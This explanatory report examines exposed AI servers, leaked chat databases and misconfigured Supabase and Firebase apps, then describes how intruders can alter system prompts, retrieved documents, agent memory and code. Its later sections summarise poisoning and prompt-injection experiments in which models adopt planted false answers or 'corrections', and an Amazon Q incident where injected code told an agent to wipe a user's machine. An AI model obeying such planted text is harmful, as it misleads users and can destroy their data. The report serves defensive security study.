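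SentinelLABS made 7.23 million observations in 293 days, or about 24,700 a day. If each observation represents one host on one day, that average falls within the range of the snapshots, and the two kinds of count are consistent. Only 13% of the hosts, about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times, but they produced nearly 76% of all observations. Another 36%, or about 63,000, appeared exactly once. The 293-day list therefore combines a fairly stable group of servers with many that appeared only briefly.

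Some of those appearances are probably the same machines at new addresses, because many internet providers change a home connection's address from time to time. Suppose 1,000 home machines run Ollama continuously and each gets a new address every 30 days. A scanner would find 1,000 hosts on any given day. Over 293 days, each machine would use ten addresses, so if no address repeats, the scanner would list 10,000 hosts for the same 1,000 machines.

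The result depends heavily on how often addresses change:

| New address | Hosts found on one day | Different hosts listed after 293 days |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Every 30 days | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Every 7 days | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Every day | 1,000 | 293,000 |

Address changes also hide how long a machine has been running. If the scanner visits once a day, it records each address in the 30-day example at most 30 times, so none would be among those seen more than 100 times, even though every machine was online throughout. The count of 23,000 persistent hosts may therefore miss some long-running servers, and the figure of 175,108 almost certainly overstates the number of machines.

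It is hard to say how much of the total this explains. SentinelLABS classed 56% of the hosts as belonging to fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers, but a second way of grouping the same data put only 32% on telecom and residential networks. Rented cloud machines can also change address when customers shut them down and start new ones. Monthly address changes wouldn't produce 63,000 addresses seen only once, but daily changes would, and so would people trying Ollama for an evening.

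A snapshot is closer to the number of servers that someone could misuse now, while a cumulative total is better for estimating how many addresses had an exposed server at some point in the year, including servers their owners have since closed.

Hou and colleagues' figure of 155,423 Ollama services is the hardest to reconcile with the other counts, because it came from one search yet is as large as the year-long totals. When tested, 80% of the sampled servers answered, which suggests that most were still running and that out-of-date records in FOFA are not the main reason for the high count. Only a little over 32,000 of the services found on Ollama's port lacked encryption, about the same number as in the snapshots. These look most like ordinary Ollama servers, because Ollama doesn't encrypt connections by itself. The rest could be duplicates, decoys or records with missing details, but the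 study doesn't establish what they are.

SentinelLABS also found that over 48% of the hosts in its study advertised tool use, which it described as the ability to run code and contact other systems. That overstates the label, which in Ollama means only that a model can write a request for a tool. Another program has to carry out the request, and a scan of the Ollama server can't show whether such a program exists. But a scan can read the label only if the host responds to queries about its models without a login, so the label is evidence that these hosts were open as well as exposed to the internet.

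### Duplicates and decoys

One machine can look like thousands of services even if its address never changes. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under a single domain name, all on two addresses. They suggest that such clusters come from automated hosting with ready-made software images. Counting these services by name gives 6,206, compared with two when counting by address. Several machines can also look like one, because those in an office or a home may share a public address.

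Honeypots, which are decoys made to look like real servers, also inflate the counts. Ollure, a honeypot built by Elzer and colleagues, answers on Ollama's usual port and lists models it doesn't have. It also returns prepared replies to prompts, so it could pass Intruder's "Hello" test. Researchers can reduce this error by filtering out known decoys, but they are more likely to miss the convincing ones.

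### How fast is exposure growing?

The most recent overall count comes from Censys, which found AI-related software at 164,088 addresses in October 2025 and at 267,915 in July 2026, an increase of 63% (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*). The July figure is lower than Hou and colleagues' 320,102, but this doesn't show that exposure has fallen, because the two counts used different methods. Hou and colleagues counted services across 15 products, whereas Censys counted addresses across 44, so a machine running both Ollama and Open WebUI appears only once in the Censys count.

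The total depends heavily on which products are counted. The largest entry is n8n, a workflow automation tool, with 113,926 hosts. It can connect AI agents to other services, but it began as general automation software, and some of these servers may do no AI work. Hou and colleagues didn't include n8n, but they did include FastAPI, a general toolkit for building web services that also has many uses outside AI.

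The second-largest entry is OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines. Its first version with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026. Six days later Censys found two exposed panels, and by 7 April it found 85,478. Its final report counted fewer, a little over 54,000 (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*). Even that lower count could account for about half of the nine-month increase. Without OpenClaw, growth would have been closer to 30%, unless many of its panels share addresses with other products on the list. A single popular release can therefore change the overall total, and exposure can also fall quickly.

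*Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys could read the version number on 89% of exposed n8n servers, and that 76% of those, about 77,000 servers, ran a version affected by at least one critical flaw. The typical one was about four months behind the latest release. This is reasonable evidence that many n8n servers need updating, but it doesn't prove that an outsider could break into them. Censys, which sells tools for finding exposed systems, makes the same reservation in its report.

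Censys's totals also changed between the preview of its report and the final version. In the preview, Censys (2026) counted about 183,000 addresses in October 2025 and more than 294,000 nine months later, across 43 tools. The final figures are about 19,000 and 26,000 lower, respectively, although they cover one more product. Censys may have removed false matches, as it did for industrial control systems in the same report. Cybersecurity Dive first reported 138,000 of those systems, based on the preview, and Censys cut the figure to 134,000 after a closer look showed that some were probably not real devices. Its note about that correction covers only the industrial systems, so the reason for the lower AI totals is uncertain.

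The growth rate hardly changed, from 61% in the preview to 63% in the final report. Errors that affect both dates about equally largely cancel out when one total is divided by the other. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the count of exposed services on either date.

### The 230,000 Ray servers

Oligo, the company that named the ShadowRay attacks, reported 230,000 exposed Ray servers in *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025). This figure counts exposed servers, but readers can easily mistake it for the number of victims because the report is about a second wave of attacks on Ray. Elsewhere, the report gives the number as over 200,000 and says that only "a portion" were confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised, and that some were honeypots. A caption adds to the confusion by calling the servers in a Shodan chart "vulnerable instances".

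The report came out on 18 November 2025, eight days before Ray gained its optional token login, so any real cluster that outsiders could reach directly was also open. But it is unclear how many of the 230,000 were real clusters. Lumelsky and Elbaz say they saw only a few thousand exposed servers in their original research, yet they describe the rise to over 200,000 as tenfold, which would require a starting point of about 20,000. They don't say how much of the rise came from new clusters, decoys or changes in how Shodan recognises Ray.

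Hou and colleagues' count of 365 doesn't settle the matter, because they searched for Ray Serve, the part of Ray that serves models, not the dashboard that accepts jobs. Lumelsky and Elbaz found attackers' commands in the job histories of exposed dashboards, which is direct evidence that intruders took over some clusters. The figure of 230,000 is not an estimate of how many were taken over.

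## What leaks when databases, file stores and logs are left open?

Researchers looking inside open data stores have found passport scans, private chats, passwords and home addresses. Some of the stores had no login, and others let in anyone who signed up.

AI systems collect unusually revealing data because people type anything into a chat window, from medical symptoms to complaints about their boss. They also attach whole files, such as contracts they want summarised. Sensitive details can appear anywhere in this material, whereas an ordinary web form keeps them in known fields, such as date of birth and postcode. The operator's logs can also contain secrets, because a complete record of a request often includes the sender's access key.

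### Log databases

The typical error with a log database is to run it without a login on a machine that outsiders can reach. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek did this in January 2025, as its R1 model was making it famous. The cloud security company Wiz searched DeepSeek's public domain names and found about 30 that led to machines on the internet. Most served public material, such as the chat page and the technical documentation. The researchers then looked beyond the two ports that websites normally use and found two more that led to a ClickHouse database with no login. ClickHouse, which is designed for searching very large tables, includes a web page for typing queries, so they could list the database's tables from a browser.

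One table in DeepSeek's exposed database held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January. They included chat messages and API keys in plain text, and details of DeepSeek's internal services. Nolan (2025), in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*, covered the discovery on 31 January, so the log spanned less than four weeks. A single question can produce several log entries, so the number of conversations may be lower.

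Wiz found that visitors had full control of DeepSeek's open database, and warned that they might also have been able to fetch passwords and files from the server, depending on its settings. The researchers didn't test this because they chose only to list what was there. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it.

Vyro AI, which makes image and chat apps, left open a server running Elasticsearch, another database that companies often use for logs. Its apps had more than 150 million downloads, according to Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025), but the number of people whose data was on the server could be much smaller.

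### File stores

The large cloud providers now make new file stores private by default, so when one is open, somebody has usually changed a setting or shared a link that gives too much access.

302.ai gives its customers access to other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that anyone could read a file store 302.ai kept on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The store held 17.6 million files totalling 22.72 terabytes, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026).

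Images, video and audio made up about 22.3 of those terabytes, but much of the most personal material was in the small remainder. The size of a leak is therefore a poor guide to the harm it could do. More than 144,000 files, under 1% of the total, were chat logs that recorded each prompt and answer with the time, the model and the cost. Some included dates of birth, contact details and home addresses, which the users had probably typed in themselves. About 26,000 other files were ZIP archives of conversation summaries and attached documents.

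Some of the people in these logs had probably never heard of 302.ai. Cybernews found several conversations from the customer-support chatbot of an unnamed sex doll manufacturer, whose customers would have had no obvious way to know that an intermediary was keeping a copy. 302.ai took the files offline after Cybernews contacted it. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental but couldn't establish how it had happened.

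Leaked uploads can be more damaging than leaked chats. WotNot, an Indian company that helps other businesses build chatbots, left 346,381 files in an open Google Cloud store. They included passports, medical records, CVs and travel itineraries (Cluley, 2024, *AI chatbot startup WotNot leaks 346,000 files, including passports and medical records*).

A private file store can also leak if someone publishes a link that grants access to it. Microsoft's AI researchers published such a link on the code-sharing site GitHub so that others could download their open-source models. The link contained an Azure "shared access signature", a signed permission that let anyone with the address use it without a password. The researchers could have limited the link to reading one folder, but it opened the whole storage account and let visitors change and delete files. Wiz, which found the link in 2023, counted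 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers that contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link was set to expire in 2051. Microsoft said the incident exposed no customer data.

### Databases behind apps

Many phone and web apps send requests straight to a hosted database service, such as Supabase or Google's Firebase. Rules in the database control what each user can see. This setup saves small teams from writing and running their own server, but one badly written rule can expose every customer's records.

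Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' questions to various companies' models, had a fault in its Firebase setup. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, Firebase by default makes it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user, and in this app such a user could access the stored chats. The fault was in authorisation, because the database didn't restrict users to their own messages.

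Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* describes an independent researcher, known as Harry, who said he had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million of the app's users. He extracted and analysed a sample of one million messages from 60,000 users. The files contained each user's complete chat history, with timestamps, the model they had chosen and the name they had given the chatbot. Harry told Codeway, the app's maker, on 20 January 2026, and Codeway reportedly fixed the misconfiguration in all its apps within hours.

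Harry also built a tool to look for the same flaw elsewhere and found it in 103 of 200 iPhone apps. That suggests the error is common, but the rate may not hold for iPhone apps in general, because someone hunting for leaks has little reason to choose apps at random.

### Row-level security

An app built on Supabase usually includes a public key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Supabase designed this key to be public, so finding it is not a leak. According to Supabase's *Aikido*, a page about a partner's scanning product, the design's safety depends on row-level security, the database rules that set which rows each user may read or change.

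Permissions determine whether visitors can use a table at all, and row-level security determines which rows they get. Suppose a chat app stores three messages in a table that the public key has permission to read. The developer has written a rule that people can read a message only when logged in as its owner.

| Stored message | Rules off, visitor has only the public key | Rules on, visitor has only the public key | Rules on, visitor is logged in as Ana |
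|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: "Is this mole dangerous?" | Visible | Hidden | Visible |
| Ben: "Help me write my resignation letter" | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |
| Carla: "Please deliver it to 4 Mill Lane" | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |

Normal testing won't reveal that the rules are off, because the app's page requests only Ana's messages when she logs in. But a visitor can copy the public key from the page and use it to request all three rows directly from the database.

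Turning on row-level security without writing any rules blocks all access through the public key. That works for an internal table, but it stops the app from showing people their own messages. A developer in a hurry might then add a rule that lets everyone read the whole table again.

The rules also don't hide individual columns. Many apps let everyone read the table of user profiles so that names and pictures appear on the site. Abbi Labs points out in *Does your public profiles table hand out everyone's email?* (2026) that if the table also has a column for email addresses, visitors can request those too, even if no page displays them. It recommends moving private fields into a separate table where users can read only their own row. Missing rules can also let outsiders alter the data an app relies on.

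### The 16,326 readable Supabase databases

In September 2026 the security company UpGuard reported 16,326 Supabase databases with tables that outsiders could read. *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, describes how UpGuard counted them. The company collected about 300,000 domains that showed signs of using Supabase. It looked for the database's address and public key in each site's code, then checked whether the key gave access to a table called "users", which many apps have. If there was no such table, the database's reply sometimes included the name of another available table.

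This is better evidence than a port scan, because UpGuard tested whether the databases would return data. The method probably missed some leaks, since an app can protect its users table but leave its messages table open. The 16,326 databases equal about 5% of the number of domains, but this is only a rough guide because several domains can share one database.

UpGuard didn't download everything it could reach. It mainly studied table structures and column names, and in more than half of the databases these pointed to personal information. Fewer databases appeared to hold passwords or login tokens, and a small number had columns that looked like bank card details. A column called "password" might be empty or full of test data, so the researchers examined several databases more closely. They found these real records among others:

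| Service | What outsiders could read |
|---|---|
| Platform for makers of adult content | Records of 65,467 users, including identity-document details, and over 100,000 private messages |
| One-time login codes | Over 100,000 text messages, some of them ordinary conversations between strangers |
| Car parking | Phone numbers, number plates and visit histories of over 100,000 customers |
| Help with moving to Canada | Nearly 5,000 customer records and 884 unencrypted passwords |
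| Consular service of an African country | Personal details and addresses of 25,000 people |

Most of these services have no obvious connection with AI models, but developers use AI to build such apps. Antipov explains that an AI agent can create the tables, connect them to the app and get it working without setting restrictions for each type of user. AI agents now create 60% of new Supabase databases, according to *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026). Neither figure shows whether agents omit these restrictions more often than people do.

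Other scans have found leaks in between 2% and 11% of the apps they covered. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) found that 39 of the apps, or 3.6%, had tables that anyone with the public key could read in full. The 98% in its title includes apps with any kind of flaw, and about half of the flaws were of low severity or merely informational. In 2025, a researcher found readable databases behind 170 of 1,645 apps, or 10%, made with Lovable, a tool that builds software from a plain description, according to a social media post reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025). Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*, gives a second-hand figure of about 4,000 leaking apps among 159,041 made with Lovable, or 2.5%. The lower share could mean that Lovable's apps have become safer, but it could also come from a different test or a broader sample.

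CVE-2025-48757 covers the missing row rules in Lovable's apps. Lovable disputes the CVE, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. Anyscale used a similar argument to defend Ray's missing login, but Ray's users are mostly engineers. The argument is weaker for Lovable, since many people choose it because they can't program, and they are unlikely to know that a database needs row rules.

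Supabase (2026) acknowledged that row-level security can be complex for developers new to it, and said most of its 2025 security changes were about safer defaults and better tools. Tables that people create in its control panel now have row-level security switched on, but Antipov warns that agents and other outside tools can create tables in ways that bypass this protection. In a broader change, on 30 May 2026 Supabase began to phase out the automatic permissions that made new tables reachable from outside, starting with new projects. It planned to extend this to existing projects on 30 October. Tables that already exist keep their old permissions, so the change doesn't close the databases that UpGuard found.

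### RedAccess and the 5,000 open apps

While UpGuard tested the databases behind apps, the Israeli security company RedAccess checked whether strangers could open the apps themselves. askhoma's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*, a repost of a WIRED article, reports that RedAccess used Google and Bing to find apps made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. More than 5,000 of them had virtually no security. Many opened for anyone who had the web address, and others let visitors in with any email address. About 40% of these exposed sensitive data, including medical information, company strategy documents and logs of customer conversations. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* puts the number at close to 2,000 apps.

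Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports instead that RedAccess found 380,000 publicly accessible "assets", about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. That is hard to reconcile with 2,000 sensitive apps, unless an "asset" is something smaller than an app. The 2,000 figure is safer to use because it comes with a clearer description of what RedAccess counted.

Neither version gives the share of AI-built apps that leak. Search engines list only the pages they have found, and many of the 380,000 assets were presumably meant to be public. Some of the leaks were real, since Axios checked several apps itself, including one where a shipping company kept details of its vessels. RedAccess's researchers blamed the default settings in some of the tools, which made an app public unless its creator changed them.

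### Web portals and publishing systems

The company behind Bondu, an AI toy that talks with children, had a web portal that showed transcripts of those conversations. Anyone with a Gmail account could log in and read them, according to the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). The portal used Google to confirm a visitor's identity but didn't check whether that visitor was allowed to see the transcripts. The company fixed the flaw after security researchers discovered it.

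Publishing systems can leak a company's own plans. In March 2026 Fortune reported that outsiders could read close to 3,000 unpublished files in a store connected to Anthropic's website, including a draft post about an AI model the company hadn't announced. The publishing system made uploaded files public unless staff marked them private, so a draft could be public before any page linked to it, and people who knew how the store arranged its addresses could find it. Anthropic attributed the leak to human error in configuring the system.

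### Vector databases

A company that loads its documents into a vector database makes a second copy of them, often with weaker protection than the originals. Chroma is a vector database popular for small projects, and the version that people run themselves has had no built-in login since its 1.0 release in 2025. That year UpGuard described a chatbot company's open Chroma server, which contained survey answers and email addresses from several hundred people who make designs for the website Canva.

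Anyone who finds an open Chroma server can usually read its text without special techniques, because the database stores the original passages with their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Recovering text from embeddings matters when someone obtains only the embeddings, for instance because a company has deleted the passages or considers the embeddings anonymous.

Embeddings can reveal the text they were made from. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages (roughly 25 words) word for word. Their program guessed the text, embedded the guess, compared the result with the target embedding, and revised the guess until the two were close. It also recovered people's full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Exact recovery was much rarer for longer passages, and many vector databases store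 passages of several hundred words.

Morris and colleagues' method needed access to the model that had produced the embeddings, and a separate program trained to reverse it. Later work has relaxed both requirements, though it recovers text less accurately. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov recovered the main content of texts without the specially trained program, though not always the exact words. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues worked without access to the original model. They converted its embeddings into those of a model they knew, and could then infer the documents' subjects and some details. Embeddings therefore need as much protection as the documents they came from.

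### Data found open and data known to have been taken

In most of these cases, researchers showed that outsiders could read the data, but not that criminals had done so. Cybernews found no sign that anyone had copied 302.ai's files for malicious purposes, but copying may have left no trace, because cloud file stores often don't record who reads each file unless the owner turns on logging. At least one outsider, Harry, did take data from Chat & Ask AI, extracting a million messages to study them. Nobody knows whether others had done the same before Codeway fixed the error.

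The best evidence of actual theft comes from a study in which the security researcher HD Moore and his team sent nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains the design. Some secrets were access keys for empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and others were passwords or unique web addresses. Each secret went into one prompt to one provider, and Moore controlled the systems where someone might try to use it, so he could tell which provider had leaked it if anyone did.

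*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published by the industrial security company Dragos, reports breaches at three providers. Faisal adds that the providers didn't know about the breaches, and that some resellers were logging the prompts that passed through their systems. Some services also kept prompts despite a "zero data retention" setting. McDaniel (2026) reports in *Dragos Canary Study* that somebody tested stolen AWS keys within hours. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools that catch secrets before they leave a company, but the finding is Moore's.

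The bait showed which provider a secret had leaked from, but not how the thief got in. The thief could have used an open log database, a stolen staff password or a flaw in the provider's software. There may also have been more than three breaches, because a thief who copied the prompts but never tried the secrets in them would have left no trace.

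## What can an intruder change in what a model is told or says?

An outsider who can edit a company's data as well as read it can change how its AI system behaves for every user, without altering the model itself. Much of a chatbot's behavior depends on stored data, such as its instructions, the documents it looks up and the settings that decide which model answers. The model receives the instructions and documents as text and has no reliable way to check whether someone has altered them.

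| What the intruder changes | What the change could do | Would users notice? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Alter how the model handles every request | Only if the answers become strange | Real unauthorised changes |
| Retrieved documents | Make answers on one subject false | Rarely, unless they check elsewhere | Experiments |
| Agent memory | Mislead an agent in later tasks | Rarely | Demonstration on a test system |
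| Workflow definition | Load other documents, skip a check or run other programs | Probably not | Real intrusion, but to run programs |
| Provider address | Send prompts to the intruder's own server | Not if the server returns genuine answers | Possible in principle |
| Model file | Replace the model | Not if it mostly behaves as before | Researchers found writable files |
| Application code | Record or alter anything the program handles | Not if the program keeps working | Real intrusion, but to steal keys |

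In the real intrusions, outsiders mostly used their access to run programs and steal keys. The evidence that planted documents can mislead a model comes from experiments.

### System prompts

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an application adds to every conversation, such as "Answer only questions about our products". Some companies keep it in a database so that staff can edit it without releasing new software, but an intruder who can write to that database can also edit the prompt.

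The consulting firm McKinsey stored the prompts for its internal chatbot, Lilli, in this way, according to *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* by CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall's AI agent found public documentation for more than 200 addresses where programs could send Lilli requests. Most required a login, but 22 didn't. One of the 22 saved users' searches to the database and had an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider slip database commands into a request. CodeWall says the agent could read and write the whole database within two hours. It also says an intruder could have used the same flaw to rewrite the prompts, but describes this only as a possibility.

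McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability on 11 March in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026). The company said it had fixed the issue within hours, and that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data. The statement doesn't mention the prompts, so the claim that outsiders could have changed them relies on CodeWall's account.

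*CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), a commentary on the case, finds the flaw credible but notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of how far its access reached. It also disputes CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail", because a database can record such changes if its owner turns on the right logging.

Users can easily notice a clumsy change to a prompt, but they might never notice one that subtly favours a brand of laptop. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes it doing so when asked about a baseball player's statistics. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised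 change to the prompt and said that whoever made it had got around the company's review process. xAI promised new checks on its own employees, which suggests that the change was made by an insider rather than an outside intruder.

In 2025, an outsider got a harmful prompt into Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that works inside a code editor. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, found that a token in the assistant's build system had wider permissions than it should have. The intruder used the token to add code to the assistant's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in the next version. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the added code gave the AI agent a prompt to wipe the user's machine and cloud resources. A syntax error stopped the code from working, and Amazon said the incident affected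 no users.

### One altered policy document

Suppose the shop's chatbot looks up a return policy that allows returns within 30 days of delivery. An intruder edits the stored passage, changing only "30 days" to "14 days".

| Customer's question | Answer before the change | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I return a laptop after three weeks?" | Yes, you have 30 days | No, the limit is 14 days |
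| "It came last week. Can I send it back?" | Yes | Yes |
| "Can I return it after two months?" | No | No |
| "How long is the warranty?" | Two years | Two years |

Only customers whose purchases are 15 to 30 days old get the wrong decision, so staff who try a few questions could easily miss the problem. The customer with the three-week-old laptop has no reason to doubt the answer unless they read the policy on the shop's website, which still gives 30 days. Switching to a better model wouldn't help, because the false passage stays in the database until someone reloads the original.

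If the intruder changes a passage's text but leaves its embedding as it was, the passage will still come up for the same questions, because the search compares embeddings.

### Experiments with planted documents

An outsider who can add documents but not edit existing ones has a harder task, because the new document has to rank among the best matches for a question and the model may also see the true passage. In *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026), the attacker could only add documents, one per question and up to 100 words each. The attacker knew each question and its correct answer but couldn't see the other documents or use the system.

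Zhurekbay and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three public collections, keeping only those that the system had answered correctly before the planting. For each question, the model received the five best-matching passages. They tested five styles of planted document on eight models. The table gives the range across the three collections for three of the styles:

| Model | States the false answer | Names the true answer and rejects it | Presents the false answer as an update |
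|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61–73% | 86–94% | 70–85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40–66% | 62–77% | 80–91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30–46% | 31–44% | 69–91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 35–49% | 48–60% | 46–60% |

The first two styles worked less often on GPT-5.5 than on GPT-5.2, but a supposed update still worked most of the time. That weakness will be hard to remove because companies connect models to document stores so that newer information can override what the models learned in training.

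These percentages are probably too high, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted a success whenever the false answer appeared in the response, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured the difference this makes in a similar experiment with a smaller model, Llama-3-8B. With one planted passage per question, the false answer appeared in 60% of responses on one set of questions and 64% on another. When a second AI model judged whether each response endorsed the false answer, the rates fell to 35% and 42%. The judge was unsure about some responses, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

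Planting five passages per question raised the share of responses containing the false answer to 96% and 92%. In all but one of those cases, a single planted passage was enough to produce the false answer, so removing four of the five might achieve very little.

In both experiments, the attacker knew the target questions in advance. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) instead wrote one false rule to match many possible commands to a simulated group of military drones and robots. They added it to a store of 60 genuine rules, and the system retrieved it as one of three rules for 17 of 20 commands. The rule reached the model in those cases, but the result doesn't show how often the model obeyed it. The attacker also knew which embedding model the system used, and a false rule would face more competition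 in a store with thousands of passages.

A planted document can also contain a command, which is called prompt injection. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models produce industrial paperwork, such as safety summaries, and planted text either in the source documents or at the end of the prompt. Claude Sonnet, the most resistant model, ignored every attempt to override its instructions. But when the planted text told it to replace correct information with false information, it did so in 45% of trials, and GPT-4o did so in every trial. Watson and colleagues suggest that this kind of text works better than an override because it resembles an ordinary request for a correction.

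An open vector database can give outsiders more power than most of these experiments assumed, because they may also be able to edit or delete the true passages. The search software may not prevent this. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) notes that FAISS, a library for searching embeddings, has no built-in document ownership or write permissions, so the application around it has to handle those checks.

### Agent memory

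Some AI agents keep notes on earlier tasks and look up the most relevant ones when they start a new task. An intruder who plants a false note can therefore mislead an agent long after leaving. The user may see only a slightly odd decision and assume it was an ordinary mistake.

Ruflo, an open-source program that coordinates coding agents, had this weakness in its default container setup. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-59726 Detail* (2026), versions before 3.16.3 let anyone who could reach the service run commands without a login, read provider keys and plant entries in the agents' learning store. *RufRoot* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the security group Noma Labs planted such entries on a test deployment. The test shows that the attack works, but not that anyone has used it against a real operator.

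Updating Ruflo closes the opening but doesn't remove entries an intruder has already planted, as both Synack's *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface* and Callahan warn. Operators also have to check or erase the agents' memory. Checking may be difficult, because a planted entry can look much like a genuine one.

### Agent accounts on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and reply to each other. Its founder said AI had written all of its code. On 31 January 2026, Wiz told the site that its Supabase database had no row-level security, so anyone could read and change every table. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a table with access keys for all 1.5 million registered agents, which belonged to only about 17,000 people.

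Anyone with one of these keys could post and send messages as the agent it belonged to. The key gave control of the agent's Moltbook account, but not of the program behind it or its owner's computer. An intruder could also have edited popular posts to include instructions for the agents that read them. Whether those agents would have followed the instructions depends on the models they used and what their owners allowed them to do.

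Wiz changed a live post on Moltbook, proving that outsiders could write to the database. By then Moltbook had blocked outsiders from reading the most sensitive tables, but it didn't block changes to posts until an hour and a quarter after that first fix. A team that tests only whether outsiders can still read its data could also miss that they can change it.

The researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the exposure independently, and 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* made it public. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* adds that 404 Media confirmed the keys were accessible and, with O'Reilly's permission, demonstrated the problem. These findings show that outsiders could have taken over agents, but Wiz reported no hostile takeovers. It did question whether posts and votes made while the database was open could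 be trusted.

### Workflows, provider addresses and model files

A workflow definition lists the steps around a model, such as loading new documents every night or checking answers before customers see them. An intruder could add a false document to the nightly load or remove the check. In the Kestra intrusion, Microsoft found that outsiders created their own workflows to run commands, collect secrets and mine cryptocurrency, but it reported no attempt to change a model's answers.

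Changing a provider's address could be even harder to notice. An AI gateway stores the address of each provider it uses, and an intruder could replace one with the address of their own server. The gateway would then send prompts there, usually with the provider key. The intruder's server could forward the prompts to the real provider and return its answers, altering only those on a chosen subject. In the LiteLLM intrusion, outsiders copied database records that could include provider addresses, but Microsoft described no changes to those records.

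Visitors to the file store that Microsoft's researchers accidentally opened could have replaced the model files in it. A retrained copy might answer almost every question as usual but give a false answer about a single product. Users would probably not notice, but the operator could check the file against a trusted copy.

### The hidden hook in RAGFlow

In the RAGFlow intrusion, outsiders became able to change the application itself. Microsoft has high confidence that they came in through the exposed application. The first sign was that the RAGFlow server fetched a web address the intruders had supplied. The address belonged to Burp Collaborator, a testing service that records which machines contact it, so the intruders could learn that the server would send requests on their behalf. This may have been server-side request forgery. The intruders ran no separate program on the machine at this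 stage.

Several days later, the intruders ran their own code inside the RAGFlow service. Microsoft has low confidence about which flaw, if any, let them do this. It lists several published flaws that could explain it, including two that require a login and one that lets an outsider overwrite files. The code ran inside the same process as the web application, so the monitoring data couldn't show which part of RAGFlow had started it.

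The intruders then searched the container for the part of RAGFlow that handles each customer's model settings. They added a hidden hook there, a piece of code that runs whenever the normal code does. They also changed RAGFlow's startup files to load the hook at every launch.

From then on, when a customer entered a model provider's key, the hook sent a copy to the intruders' server, along with the provider's name, the model and the related address. If this failed, the hook hid the error and let RAGFlow save the settings as usual, so the customer would have seen nothing wrong.

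Microsoft found no cryptocurrency mining in this case and described no changes to documents or answers. It did not say how many keys were stolen. The hook could survive a restart if the altered files remained in place, and it captured only keys that customers entered after the intruders installed it. Replacing a stolen key is the usual response, but a customer who entered the new key on the same settings page would have given it to the intruders too.

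## What can a stranger do with an open model server or stolen model keys?

A stranger with a stolen model key can use an expensive model and leave the key's owner with the charges. A stranger can use an open model server without a key. The model there is usually weaker, but the server may also reveal what other people have typed into it.

### What an open Ollama server does for anyone

On an open Ollama server, strangers can use the same functions as the owner. To find out which functions they try, Elzer and colleagues ran four copies of Ollure, their decoy Ollama server, for 84 days in the summer of 2026. The decoys ran no model, so the costs below are those the owner of a real server would face.

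| What a stranger can do | Cost to the owner | Requests to the decoys |
|---|---|---|
| List the models, their details and the software version | Reveals what the server runs | 230,841 |
| Get answers or embeddings | Electricity, and slower service for the owner's own users | 56,063 |
| Download a model to the server | Disk space and network traffic | 3,832 |
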